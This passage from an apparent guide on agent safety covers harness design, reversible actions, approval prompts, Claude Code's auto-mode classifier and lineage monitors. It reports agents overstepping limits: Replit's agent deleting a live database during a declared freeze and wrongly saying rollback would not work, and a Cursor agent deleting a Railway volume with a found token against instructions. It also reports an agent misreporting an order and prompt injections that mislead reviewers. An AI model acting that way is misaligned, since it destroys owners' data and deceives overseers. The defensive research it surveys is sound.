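Flow control's guarantees also depend on correct labels. The cautious method gives a result the labels of everything that went into it, including inputs that made no difference. Over a long task these labels accumulate until the policy blocks almost everything, a problem known as label creep. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that more precise tracking methods tend to be slow. Alternatively, a model can judge which inputs affected the result. *Sightline* (2026) tested such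 a method on a small agent under attack. The method removed more label creep than any of the seven alternatives, and a strict policy using its labels stopped all 34 attack calls.

The method kept almost all of the labels on data involved in attacks, whereas the cautious method keeps all of them. The policy check is still deterministic, so if the model wrongly drops an "untrusted" label, the check will let the call through every time.

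## Simple tools, fixed workflows and reversible actions

When the rule archived an insurer's notice by mistake, the notice's owner could still find it. Developers can build in that kind of protection deliberately by leaving the model fewer decisions, giving it tools with limited effects, and making its actions easy to undo.

### Workflows and agents

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance sets the order of the steps and the model fills in particular ones, from agents, in which the model decides what to do next.

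The clinic's rescheduling job could be a workflow. Code would read Dr Osei's bookings for 10 November, add two days to each date and check that the new slots are free. The model would only write the message to each patient. The dates in the calendar would never pass through the model, so the mix-up that moved Lewis to December could not happen. But if Lewis replied asking for a phone appointment, the workflow would have no step for that. An agent could look for a suitable slot.

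Anthropic recommends using the simplest design that works, which may mean no agent at all, and adding complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. Workflows suit well-defined tasks that need consistency, while agents suit tasks whose steps can't be listed in advance, although agents cost more and their errors can compound. Anthropic also warns that ready-made frameworks can hide the prompts and responses a developer needs to see. This advice is based more on experience with dozens of customer teams than on controlled comparisons.

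A later experiment supports this for steps that somebody can specify. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) tested agents that handle alarms by following a written procedure. Turning steps of the procedure into deterministic tools cut the error rate on 1,500 past alarms from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. Without those tools, a sub-agent sometimes substituted a similar metric for the specified one, or reached the right conclusion but reported it incorrectly to the main agent.

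CaMeL falls between a workflow and an agent because the model writes a new program for each request, and ordinary code then follows that program without changing it.

### Whether minimal harnesses perform worse

mini-SWE-agent, a research coding agent, gives the model a single tool: bash, a command shell through which it can run any program on the machine. Claude Code and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and they summarise long histories automatically. Their instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 and 7,000 tokens at every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

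Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in all three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, to see how much results vary anyway. Four of the models attempted the larger set of 447 tasks, which excludes the 45 hardest. The table gives the percentage they passed, averaged over repeat runs where there were any:

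| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (on 391 of the tasks) | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.9 | 69.7 | 66.6 |

Averaged over these models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points. Swapping the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Some combinations of harness and model showed larger differences. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it does not prompt the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

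The minimal harness has outscored model makers' own products. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. But Claude Code and Codex cost less than half as much per task and finished much sooner. Liu and Han also found that a light harness can be expensive. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104, and because each step resends the growing history, it used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

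Elaborate harnesses used to make more of a difference. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, depending on the harness. With the later Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent reached 76.8% and the much more elaborate OpenHands reached 77.6%. Adding features to an existing harness may not help. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested one model with 35 releases of the same harness. According to Liu and Han, the model's score did not improve significantly, while token use nearly doubled.

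A more complex harness is worth having when the model has a small context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model 169 tasks and a context limit of 20,480 tokens. The model solved 43 tasks when the harness supplied the full conversation, and 72 when the harness shortened old tool results and intervened in stalled work. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, found that managing the conversation history raised success on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 35.7 points with a 32,000-token limit, but only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token limit.

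Fan and colleagues also compared a shell alone with a set of eight tools that included the shell. With the shell alone, the smallest of their three Nemotron models fell from 25.2% to 10.2% on SWE-bench Verified because it kept calling tools that were no longer there. The largest rose from 65.8% to 69.4%, at about half the cost. Mistral-Medium-3.5 lost 23 points on the same benchmark, and a third of its shell-only runs ended before it had edited any file. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the work is mostly in a command line, Mistral-Medium-3.5 gained about 7 points, which is only six tasks.

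SWE-bench Verified has several known faults. It no longer separates the best models. Claude Opus 5 scores 97% in mini-SWE-agent, and Vals AI has stopped running new models on the benchmark. The fixes are also public, and in Liu and Han's early trials with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix 71% of the time. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network, but this does not help if a model saw the fixes in training. They also cite a test in which ten identical runs differed by up to 6 points, which is as large as many claimed improvements. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that upgrading its harness, test environments and token limits raised scores significantly.

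Even a perfect score would be poor evidence of safety, because the tests check only whether the software works afterwards. An agent could fix the bug, delete an unrelated backup and still pass. The comparisons ease concerns about losing performance when a strong model uses a minimal harness, but they don't show that such an agent does less damage.

### How many tools to offer

Every tool takes up space in the prompt and gives the model another chance to choose wrongly. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 example from Anthropic in which 58 tool descriptions used about 55,000 tokens before the model read any request. The most common failures were picking the wrong tool and giving it the wrong inputs, especially when tools had similar names. In *HumanMCP* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash found the right tool 98.4% of the time among 10 tools and 88.2% among 100.

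Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old, small model, and larger models may cope better. *InData* (2025) gave models either 100 data-analysis tools or only those each question required. Small models did better with the short list, while large models did better with all 100 tools. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy fell sharply as the number of available tools grew, but the tasks with more tools were also harder.

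The function of the tools probably matters more than their number. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) gave agents 25 fault-finding tasks. Removing a chat tool and a project-planning tool made no significant difference to accuracy. Also removing the tool for reading system logs lowered accuracy noticeably, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved only 6 of the 25 tasks.

### What "simple" has to mean

A short list of tools can make an agent seem safer than it is. mini-SWE-agent is easy to follow in some respects. According to its README, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the saved record is identical to the messages the model receives, and each command runs independently of the others. But a single shell command can erase a disk, upload a file or use a password stored in one.

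The size of the program is no better a guide to what an agent could do to a laptop owner's photos. The survey describes mini-SWE-agent as roughly 100 lines of Python, while Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts it at about 9,000, presumably because he counted more than the core loop.

Forty narrow tools may each be easy to understand. One that moves a file to the Trash, for example, can do nothing else. But the owner has to read forty descriptions and then consider how the tools combine. A tool that reads patients' records and a tool that sends email may each be acceptable alone, but together they can leak a medical history. Forty tools make 780 pairs, and longer sequences add more combinations.

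Narrow tools give the harness a place to attach checks. In Fan and colleagues' harness, the editing tool won't change a file that the model has not read, and it checks Python files for errors after each edit. Edits made through the shell bypass both protections, just as they bypass Claude Code's checkpoints. A tool's design can also rule out a particular mistake. Anthropic found that its coding agent confused file locations after moving to another folder, and fixed this by making the tool accept only full paths.

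Simplicity helps a reader if she can list everything the agent could change and knows how to reverse each change. An agent that can only read one folder, write drafts and move files to the Trash meets this standard. An agent with a shell meets it only inside a tight sandbox, such as one that holds a disposable copy of the folder and has no network access or stored passwords.

### Previews, drafts and ways back

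A preview, or dry run, calculates what an action would do without doing it, for example "would move 212 files to the Trash and free 38 GB". The harness should save the exact list of files and later act on that list, because the model may choose different files if it is prompted again. The harness should also check for changes since the preview, such as an edit by the owner to one of the files.

Some services make previews part of normal use. On Railway, a cloud hosting platform, changes to a project can wait in a list until the user reviews and deploys them, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Email drafts similarly let the user review a message before sending it, and delayed sending lets the user cancel for a period after approving it.

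Other measures allow recovery after an action. Soft deletion hides data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. A checkpoint can restore the database and the agent's memory along with the files, which keeps the agent's history consistent with the restored files. According to Neon, a database company, the coding platform Replit previews a checkpoint by creating a branch of the database as it stood at that point, then loading the matching code and agent memory.

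### Writing to 450 customers

An action is reversible if a person can restore the earlier state, compensable if a second action can make up for it, and irreversible if neither is possible.

Suppose the owner of a furniture shop tells an agent, "Write to the 450 customers whose sofas are delayed. Give them their new delivery dates and £20 credit each."

| Action | Group | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mark 450 orders as delayed | Reversible | Restore the saved order records |
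| Write 450 drafts | Reversible | Delete them |
| Queue the emails for 30 minutes | Reversible until they leave | Cancel the queue |
| Give £20 credit to the wrong customer | Reversible until she learns of it or spends it, then compensable | Withdraw it, or absorb the cost |
| Send a customer the wrong date | Compensable | Send a correction, and perhaps pay for a wasted day off work |
| Send one customer's address to another | Irreversible | None that removes the knowledge |

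An agent uses the same tool to send an email with a wrong date and an email with somebody else's address. The tool's name doesn't indicate how bad a mistake would be, so the safe default is for the harness to treat all sending as irreversible and run its checks beforehand.

Most of this job can be a workflow. Code selects the customers and inserts each name and date into a message that the model wrote once. The owner reads the message, the number of recipients and a few finished drafts. If the agent instead wrote every email separately and got nine dates wrong, she would have only a 34% chance of seeing at least one of the nine by reading 20 drafts at random. A program that compares every draft with the order records would find all nine if the records are right.

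Sending ten emails first and waiting a day would mean that a fault affecting every message reached only ten customers. It would probably not catch the nine wrong dates, because a batch of ten has only an 18% chance of including any of them.

The program might also crash after 180 emails. Restarting from the beginning would email those 180 people twice and might credit them twice. Conference material from AI Engineer describes the usual remedy, in which the program saves the result of each completed step and, after a restart, returns that result instead of repeating the step. If a payment goes through but its record is lost, the restarted program will try to make the payment again. The payment service must therefore detect the repeat, for instance from a unique number attached to each customer's credit.

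### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", with eleven warnings in capital letters according to SaaStr, but the freeze was only an instruction, and Replit offered no way to enforce it. The preview and live versions of the app also shared one database, which Lemkin's team had not realised, so the agent had no separate copy where mistakes would be safe.

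Replit had an undo feature. The agent told Lemkin that rolling back would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups. Lemkin needed a way to find and use the undo feature without relying on what the agent told him.

Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and restricting the agent to the development ones by default. It also announced a planning-only mode, but SaaStr doubts this would enforce a freeze. Replit's *Data recovery* now lists a recovery method for each kind of database, with seven days of history for live data on one of its paid plans.

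PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's test environment. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, despite an instruction not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked.

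According to Abdelwahab, whose account does not name the customer, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent a deletion command directly to Railway's programming interface (API). The token covered the whole account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project. Volumes deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the API deleted them immediately, so the dashboard's safeguards did not protect PocketOS.

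The API was working as documented when it deleted the volume without a waiting period. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee pointed out in the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (Railway, 2026), that the API's documentation described deletion as permanent. In its 1 May changelog, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the API, too, could now be undone for 48 hours.

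Accounts of the backups differ. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion wiped them and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full. In either case, PocketOS could not reach a backup by itself when it needed one.

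Predefined tools limit an agent only if it has no other way to act. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's predefined tools, but overstates the protection by claiming that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The PocketOS agent could run commands and read a powerful token from the disk. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented the deletion, even without an undo.

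An undo also works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. PocketOS's founder wrote about the deletion the next day, well within a 48-hour window. If nobody at the clinic noticed Lewis's wrong appointment for five weeks, the same window would already have closed.

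## Approval requests: what people are shown and what they allow

An approval request comes before an action, when there is nothing to undo. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. These requests protect users only if users read them, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of them. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

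The 93% figure doesn't prove this by itself. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so an attentive person would approve nearly everything too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reviews actions for OpenAI's Codex and approves about 99% of them, which can't be due to fatigue. A better measure is how often people refuse the requests they should refuse.

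Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured this. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is much better evidence of fatigue than the 93% figure, although testers who got through that many prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers also knew they were in a study and were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database.

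Claude Code users now approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Some of those rejections probably mean only that the user wanted something different, but a plan is also easier to judge than a command.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of file damage. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command rather than its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

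### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. It was optional at first, but since 14 August 2026 new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans start in it. The harness sorts each tool call as follows:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run immediately. So do calls that match the user's own narrow "allow" rules. The harness suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let almost anything through.
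2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, on the grounds that the user can inspect them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the call. Its quick first pass errs towards blocking. If that pass flags the call, the classifier reasons through the case before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade it with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier", and instructions hidden in a web page never reach it. But if a user says "cancel my job" without naming the job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

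When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user. Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| Test set | Error measured | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
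| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), which does not clearly authorise overwriting the project's saved history.

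*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks that were ambiguous in this way. The user's intent was clear, but the prompt left open how much the agent could change or how risky the action was. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode does not send to its classifier. Among the actions the classifier did review, it missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose the tasks to be hard. They also tested the version available in April, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since.

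### Whether the model is a better reviewer than a person

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 that it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total to 943. People might read requests far more carefully if they received three a week, though, and the experiment did not test that.

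Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of this gap may come from differences in their work. When an outside company tested prompt injection attacks on the latest Claude models, none succeeded in auto mode and 0.09% succeeded with no reviewer, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of the auto mode result.

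Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version could stop one attack in which every step looks like ordinary setup work. A software package's instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests, and the download tool steals the user's data.

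OpenAI's reviewer checks a narrower set of actions, because most of what Codex does stays inside a sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, Trębacz and colleagues count 9,280 that stayed inside the sandbox and 720 that went to the reviewer. The reviewer denied seven, and Codex found a safer route after four of those denials, which left three for a person. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. But red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, misled it into approving some commands. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system to give deterministic guarantees. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

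### How a permitted step completes a forbidden workflow

Even a person who reads every request carefully can approve something she has forbidden. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to match up supplier invoices and report the result to an outside auditor, but lets it send "summary totals only". Following hidden instructions in one supplier's note, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

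Nothing in that request looks wrong. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and has no reason to suspect the file name. The violation comes from an earlier step, when the agent put forbidden data into the file.

Lineage tracking keeps a record of where each file came from. A recorder outside the agent notes every operation with its actual inputs and effects, and never relies on the agent's description of them. When the agent writes a new file $z'$ after reading inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the file inherits the lineage $L$ of every input:

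$$L(z') \supseteq L(z_1) \cup \cdots \cup L(z_k)$$

This is cautious in the same way as the labels in information-flow control. The lineage of report.csv therefore includes the raw invoice rows. Lineage alone can't show whether the agent broke the user's restriction, because a file containing only totals would also be derived from those rows. The monitor must also compare how the agent derived the file with the restriction. It then returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

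Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen on this record, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. The screen shows the user's restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and the combined effect: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events behind that statement. The screen does not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to decide whether it breaks the restriction.

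### Four versions of the same request

To test the screen, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four versions of the approval request. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them on unsafe requests, which gave 960 decisions in total.

| What the reviewer received | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Median time per decision |
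|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The third version added the user's restriction and the log together, so the study can't separate their effects. Separating them would be useful because repeating "summary totals only" above the buttons would take much less work than recording and displaying a full history.

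The benefit of organising the facts is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, volunteers with the ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those with the chronological log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, which is consistent with a large benefit, no benefit or a small harm. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the study (publicly fix their analysis plan before collecting data), and they call the results exploratory. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. A ledger ought to help most in these cases, and Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain them.

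The volunteers also approved fewer benign requests, so general suspicion could explain some of the improvement. It doesn't explain all of it, because refusals of unsafe requests rose from 54 to 91 out of 120 between the first version and the last, while refusals of benign ones rose only from 10 to 17. But half the requests in the study were unsafe. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe and refusal rates stayed the same, people using the ledger would refuse roughly 190 more harmless requests for every additional unsafe one they stopped.

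More careful requests also take longer to answer. At the median times in the study, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the ledger. Few people who already find the short description tiresome would accept the extra time for every action.

### Using the monitor as a gate

The same monitor can block actions without asking anybody. Hossain and colleagues tested this separately, with two small, older open models as agents. When the system approved everything, the first agent carried out unauthorised actions in 52 of 120 attacked runs (43.3%). When the monitor blocked every action it labelled "violation" or "unknown", the number of such runs fell to six (5.0%). For the second agent, it fell from 58 to seven. With blocking, each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 benign runs.

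In another test on 120 prepared violations, the monitor caught 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Lineage helped most with violations spread over several steps, where the monitor caught 69 of 80 with lineage and 48 without it.

These results assume a complete record, which Hossain and colleagues acknowledge real tools may not provide. When parts of the record were missing, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80. It also blocked every "unknown" case, so the agents completed 76.7% of benign runs. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person and stating clearly what evidence is missing.

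A ledger can also create misplaced trust. In the study with volunteers, every statement about consequences was correct, but a real monitor will sometimes miss a source. A reviewer who has come to rely on its summaries may then approve a request that she would have questioned if she had seen only a plain log. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should include wrong summaries and measure whether reviewers catch them.

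### Rules that people write in advance

Standing rules could spare people most approval requests by allowing or blocking whole classes of action before the agent starts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested whether people without a software background would use them that way. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the tasks they had set, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

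One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model automatically allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

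The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, participants who wrote them blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than those with the model. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The comparison with the model also provides little evidence about products like auto mode, because Yan's model could not block anything.

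The rules gave weak protection because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants explicitly approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically. Participants approved 67% of the overreach that an "ask" rule referred to them, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. If they had been as strict as that group on each type of action, the rules would have blocked about 61% of overreach, roughly the same as per-action approval.

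Yan's experiment doesn't show why participants with rules were less strict. They received fewer requests than those who decided on every action (10.9 on average, compared with 18), so the number of requests is not an obvious cause. Perhaps setting up rules made people feel that they had already been careful. People who would have refused most often may have chosen "never" in their rules, so their refusals do not appear among the answers to requests. This could account for some of the gap in approval rates, but not for the extra overreach in the group as a whole.

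Writing the rules did not reliably save time either, once Yan counted setup time. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control although their actual protection differed, so a permission screen can make people feel safe without improving their protection.

Not all participants were assigned at random. After the first 100 submissions, Yan put all new participants in the rules group because it was too small. The result was much the same without them, with the rules group blocking 25.0 points less overreach than the per-action approval group. Yan preregistered the main comparisons but not the analysis of how overreach got through.

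### Better information or a firmer decision

In the invoice example, the reviewer lacked the facts that made the request unacceptable. Yan's participants had a plain description of every action, including any amount, recipient or data involved, and still approved a good deal of overreach, so more information would probably have made less difference to them than to the invoice reviewer. Those approvals were not necessarily all mistakes, because someone who knowingly agrees to $12 of travel insurance may simply want it. Hossain and colleagues' unsafe requests broke an explicit restriction, so approving one was clearly an error.

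A "never" rule settles a decision in advance. All the actions in Yan's private-information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any of the assigned work. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". However, they did not know which actions would come up that day, and elsewhere "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. Yan suggests showing people examples of what each rule would cover before they choose, and offering narrower rules based on their repeated decisions, such as allowing messages to one particular person. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, caution that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a tool that learned from them could turn careless approvals into permanent permissions.

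The user had already decided on "summary totals only". An approval request reopens that decision, and even with the ledger, volunteers approved 24% of unsafe requests. If a monitor enforces the restriction instead, no one can approve a violation by mistake. It makes sense to have the monitor block the violations it can identify, and to reserve requests for cases where the user has not decided or the evidence is incomplete. People would then get fewer requests and could spend half a minute on each.

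Neither study tested that combination, and simulated tasks are a poor guide to how people would behave under it. Nobody stood to lose money or private data, so the volunteers may have been less careful than they would be at home. But they also met far more bad requests than a real user would. With the shortest request, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe actions, while Anthropic's testers, who met one dangerous command per session, refused 13.6%. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but people would probably be less alert when bad requests are rare. The two studies' sessions lasted about 20 and 11 minutes, too short for anyone to form a habit of clicking "approve", as they might over several weeks, or to replace "ask" with "never" after a serious mistake.

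## How people come to rely on agents they can inspect

People supervising an agent answer its approval requests, but they also decide whether to watch it work, whether to open its log, how carefully to read its report, and when to stop checking. Being able to inspect the agent might improve those decisions. It might also reassure people without improving their judgement, or inspection might be so tedious that they end up relying on records they never open.

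Researchers can tell these outcomes apart by giving people a mix of right and wrong results. If inspection improves judgement, people should accept more of the right results and fewer of the wrong ones. If it only reassures them, they should accept more of both. If it tires them, they should check the records less over time.

### Explanations and over-reliance

The older experiments concern AI systems that give advice, not agents that act. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), 1,626 people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They saw an AI's recommended answer and its confidence in that answer, and the AI was about as accurate as they were. Some participants also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that most influenced the AI.

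People working with the AI did better than people or the AI did alone, but explanations added no significant benefit beyond the confidence figure. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Earlier experiments that seemed to show explanations help used AI systems much more accurate than the participants. In one test on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI about 75%. In such a test, anything that persuades people to agree with the AI raises their score, even if it doesn't help them understand. Studies of agents could have the same flaw. If an agent is right 95% of the time, a display that merely reassures people will appear to improve their decisions.

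In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for the answer the AI had rejected. This reduced over-reliance somewhat, presumably because people considered the alternative, but overall accuracy was lower than with the one-sided explanation.

### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest that explanations often fail to help because people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and many explanations take about as much effort to check as the task. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on hard mazes but did not change it on easy ones. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it further, and people also relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer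 earned them more money.

A simplified version of this trade-off is that a check is worth making when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the result is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the check would reveal the error, $L$ is the loss if nobody catches it, and $c$ is the verification cost. Suppose the clinic's scheduling agent gets one job in 20 wrong, a mistake costs £60, and looking at the calendar catches 90% of mistakes. Each check is then worth £2.70, well above the cost of a minute of the receptionist's time. If the agent improves to one mistake in 200 jobs, a check is worth 27p, and she may reasonably stop. But then she catches none of the remaining mistakes and loses the evidence she would need to notice that an update had made the agent worse.

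A display can make checking easier without making it more likely to reveal errors. People also have to guess how likely a check is to reveal an error, and if they guess too high, a quick look gives them more confidence than it should. Mazes largely avoid this problem because anyone who follows the proposed route can see whether it reaches the exit. But an agent's record may list every web page it opened without showing that it missed a better one.

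Forcing people to think before they accept an AI's answer can reduce their reliance on right answers as well as wrong ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found this effect with interventions such as making people wait for the AI's explanation. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a display helps.

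### A clearer display and false confidence

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested displays for an actual agent, Microsoft's research system Magentic-UI, which browses the web and shows its user a running description of its steps, with screenshots. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company, although most of the tasks were everyday ones.

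In the first study, participants used the ordinary display and often missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right figure. In another task, the agent wrote that it had added three items to a restaurant order. The participant believed it, but the order contained only two.

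The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist. The checklist listed what had to be true for the answer to be right and what the agent had assumed, such as that the family wanted no guest tickets. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each format was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the gap.

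Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. But a flowchart can show a sensible sequence of steps even when the agent carried out one of them badly.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace, so that clicking a requirement showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the ordinary display for four and the new one for the other four. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

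| Measure | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
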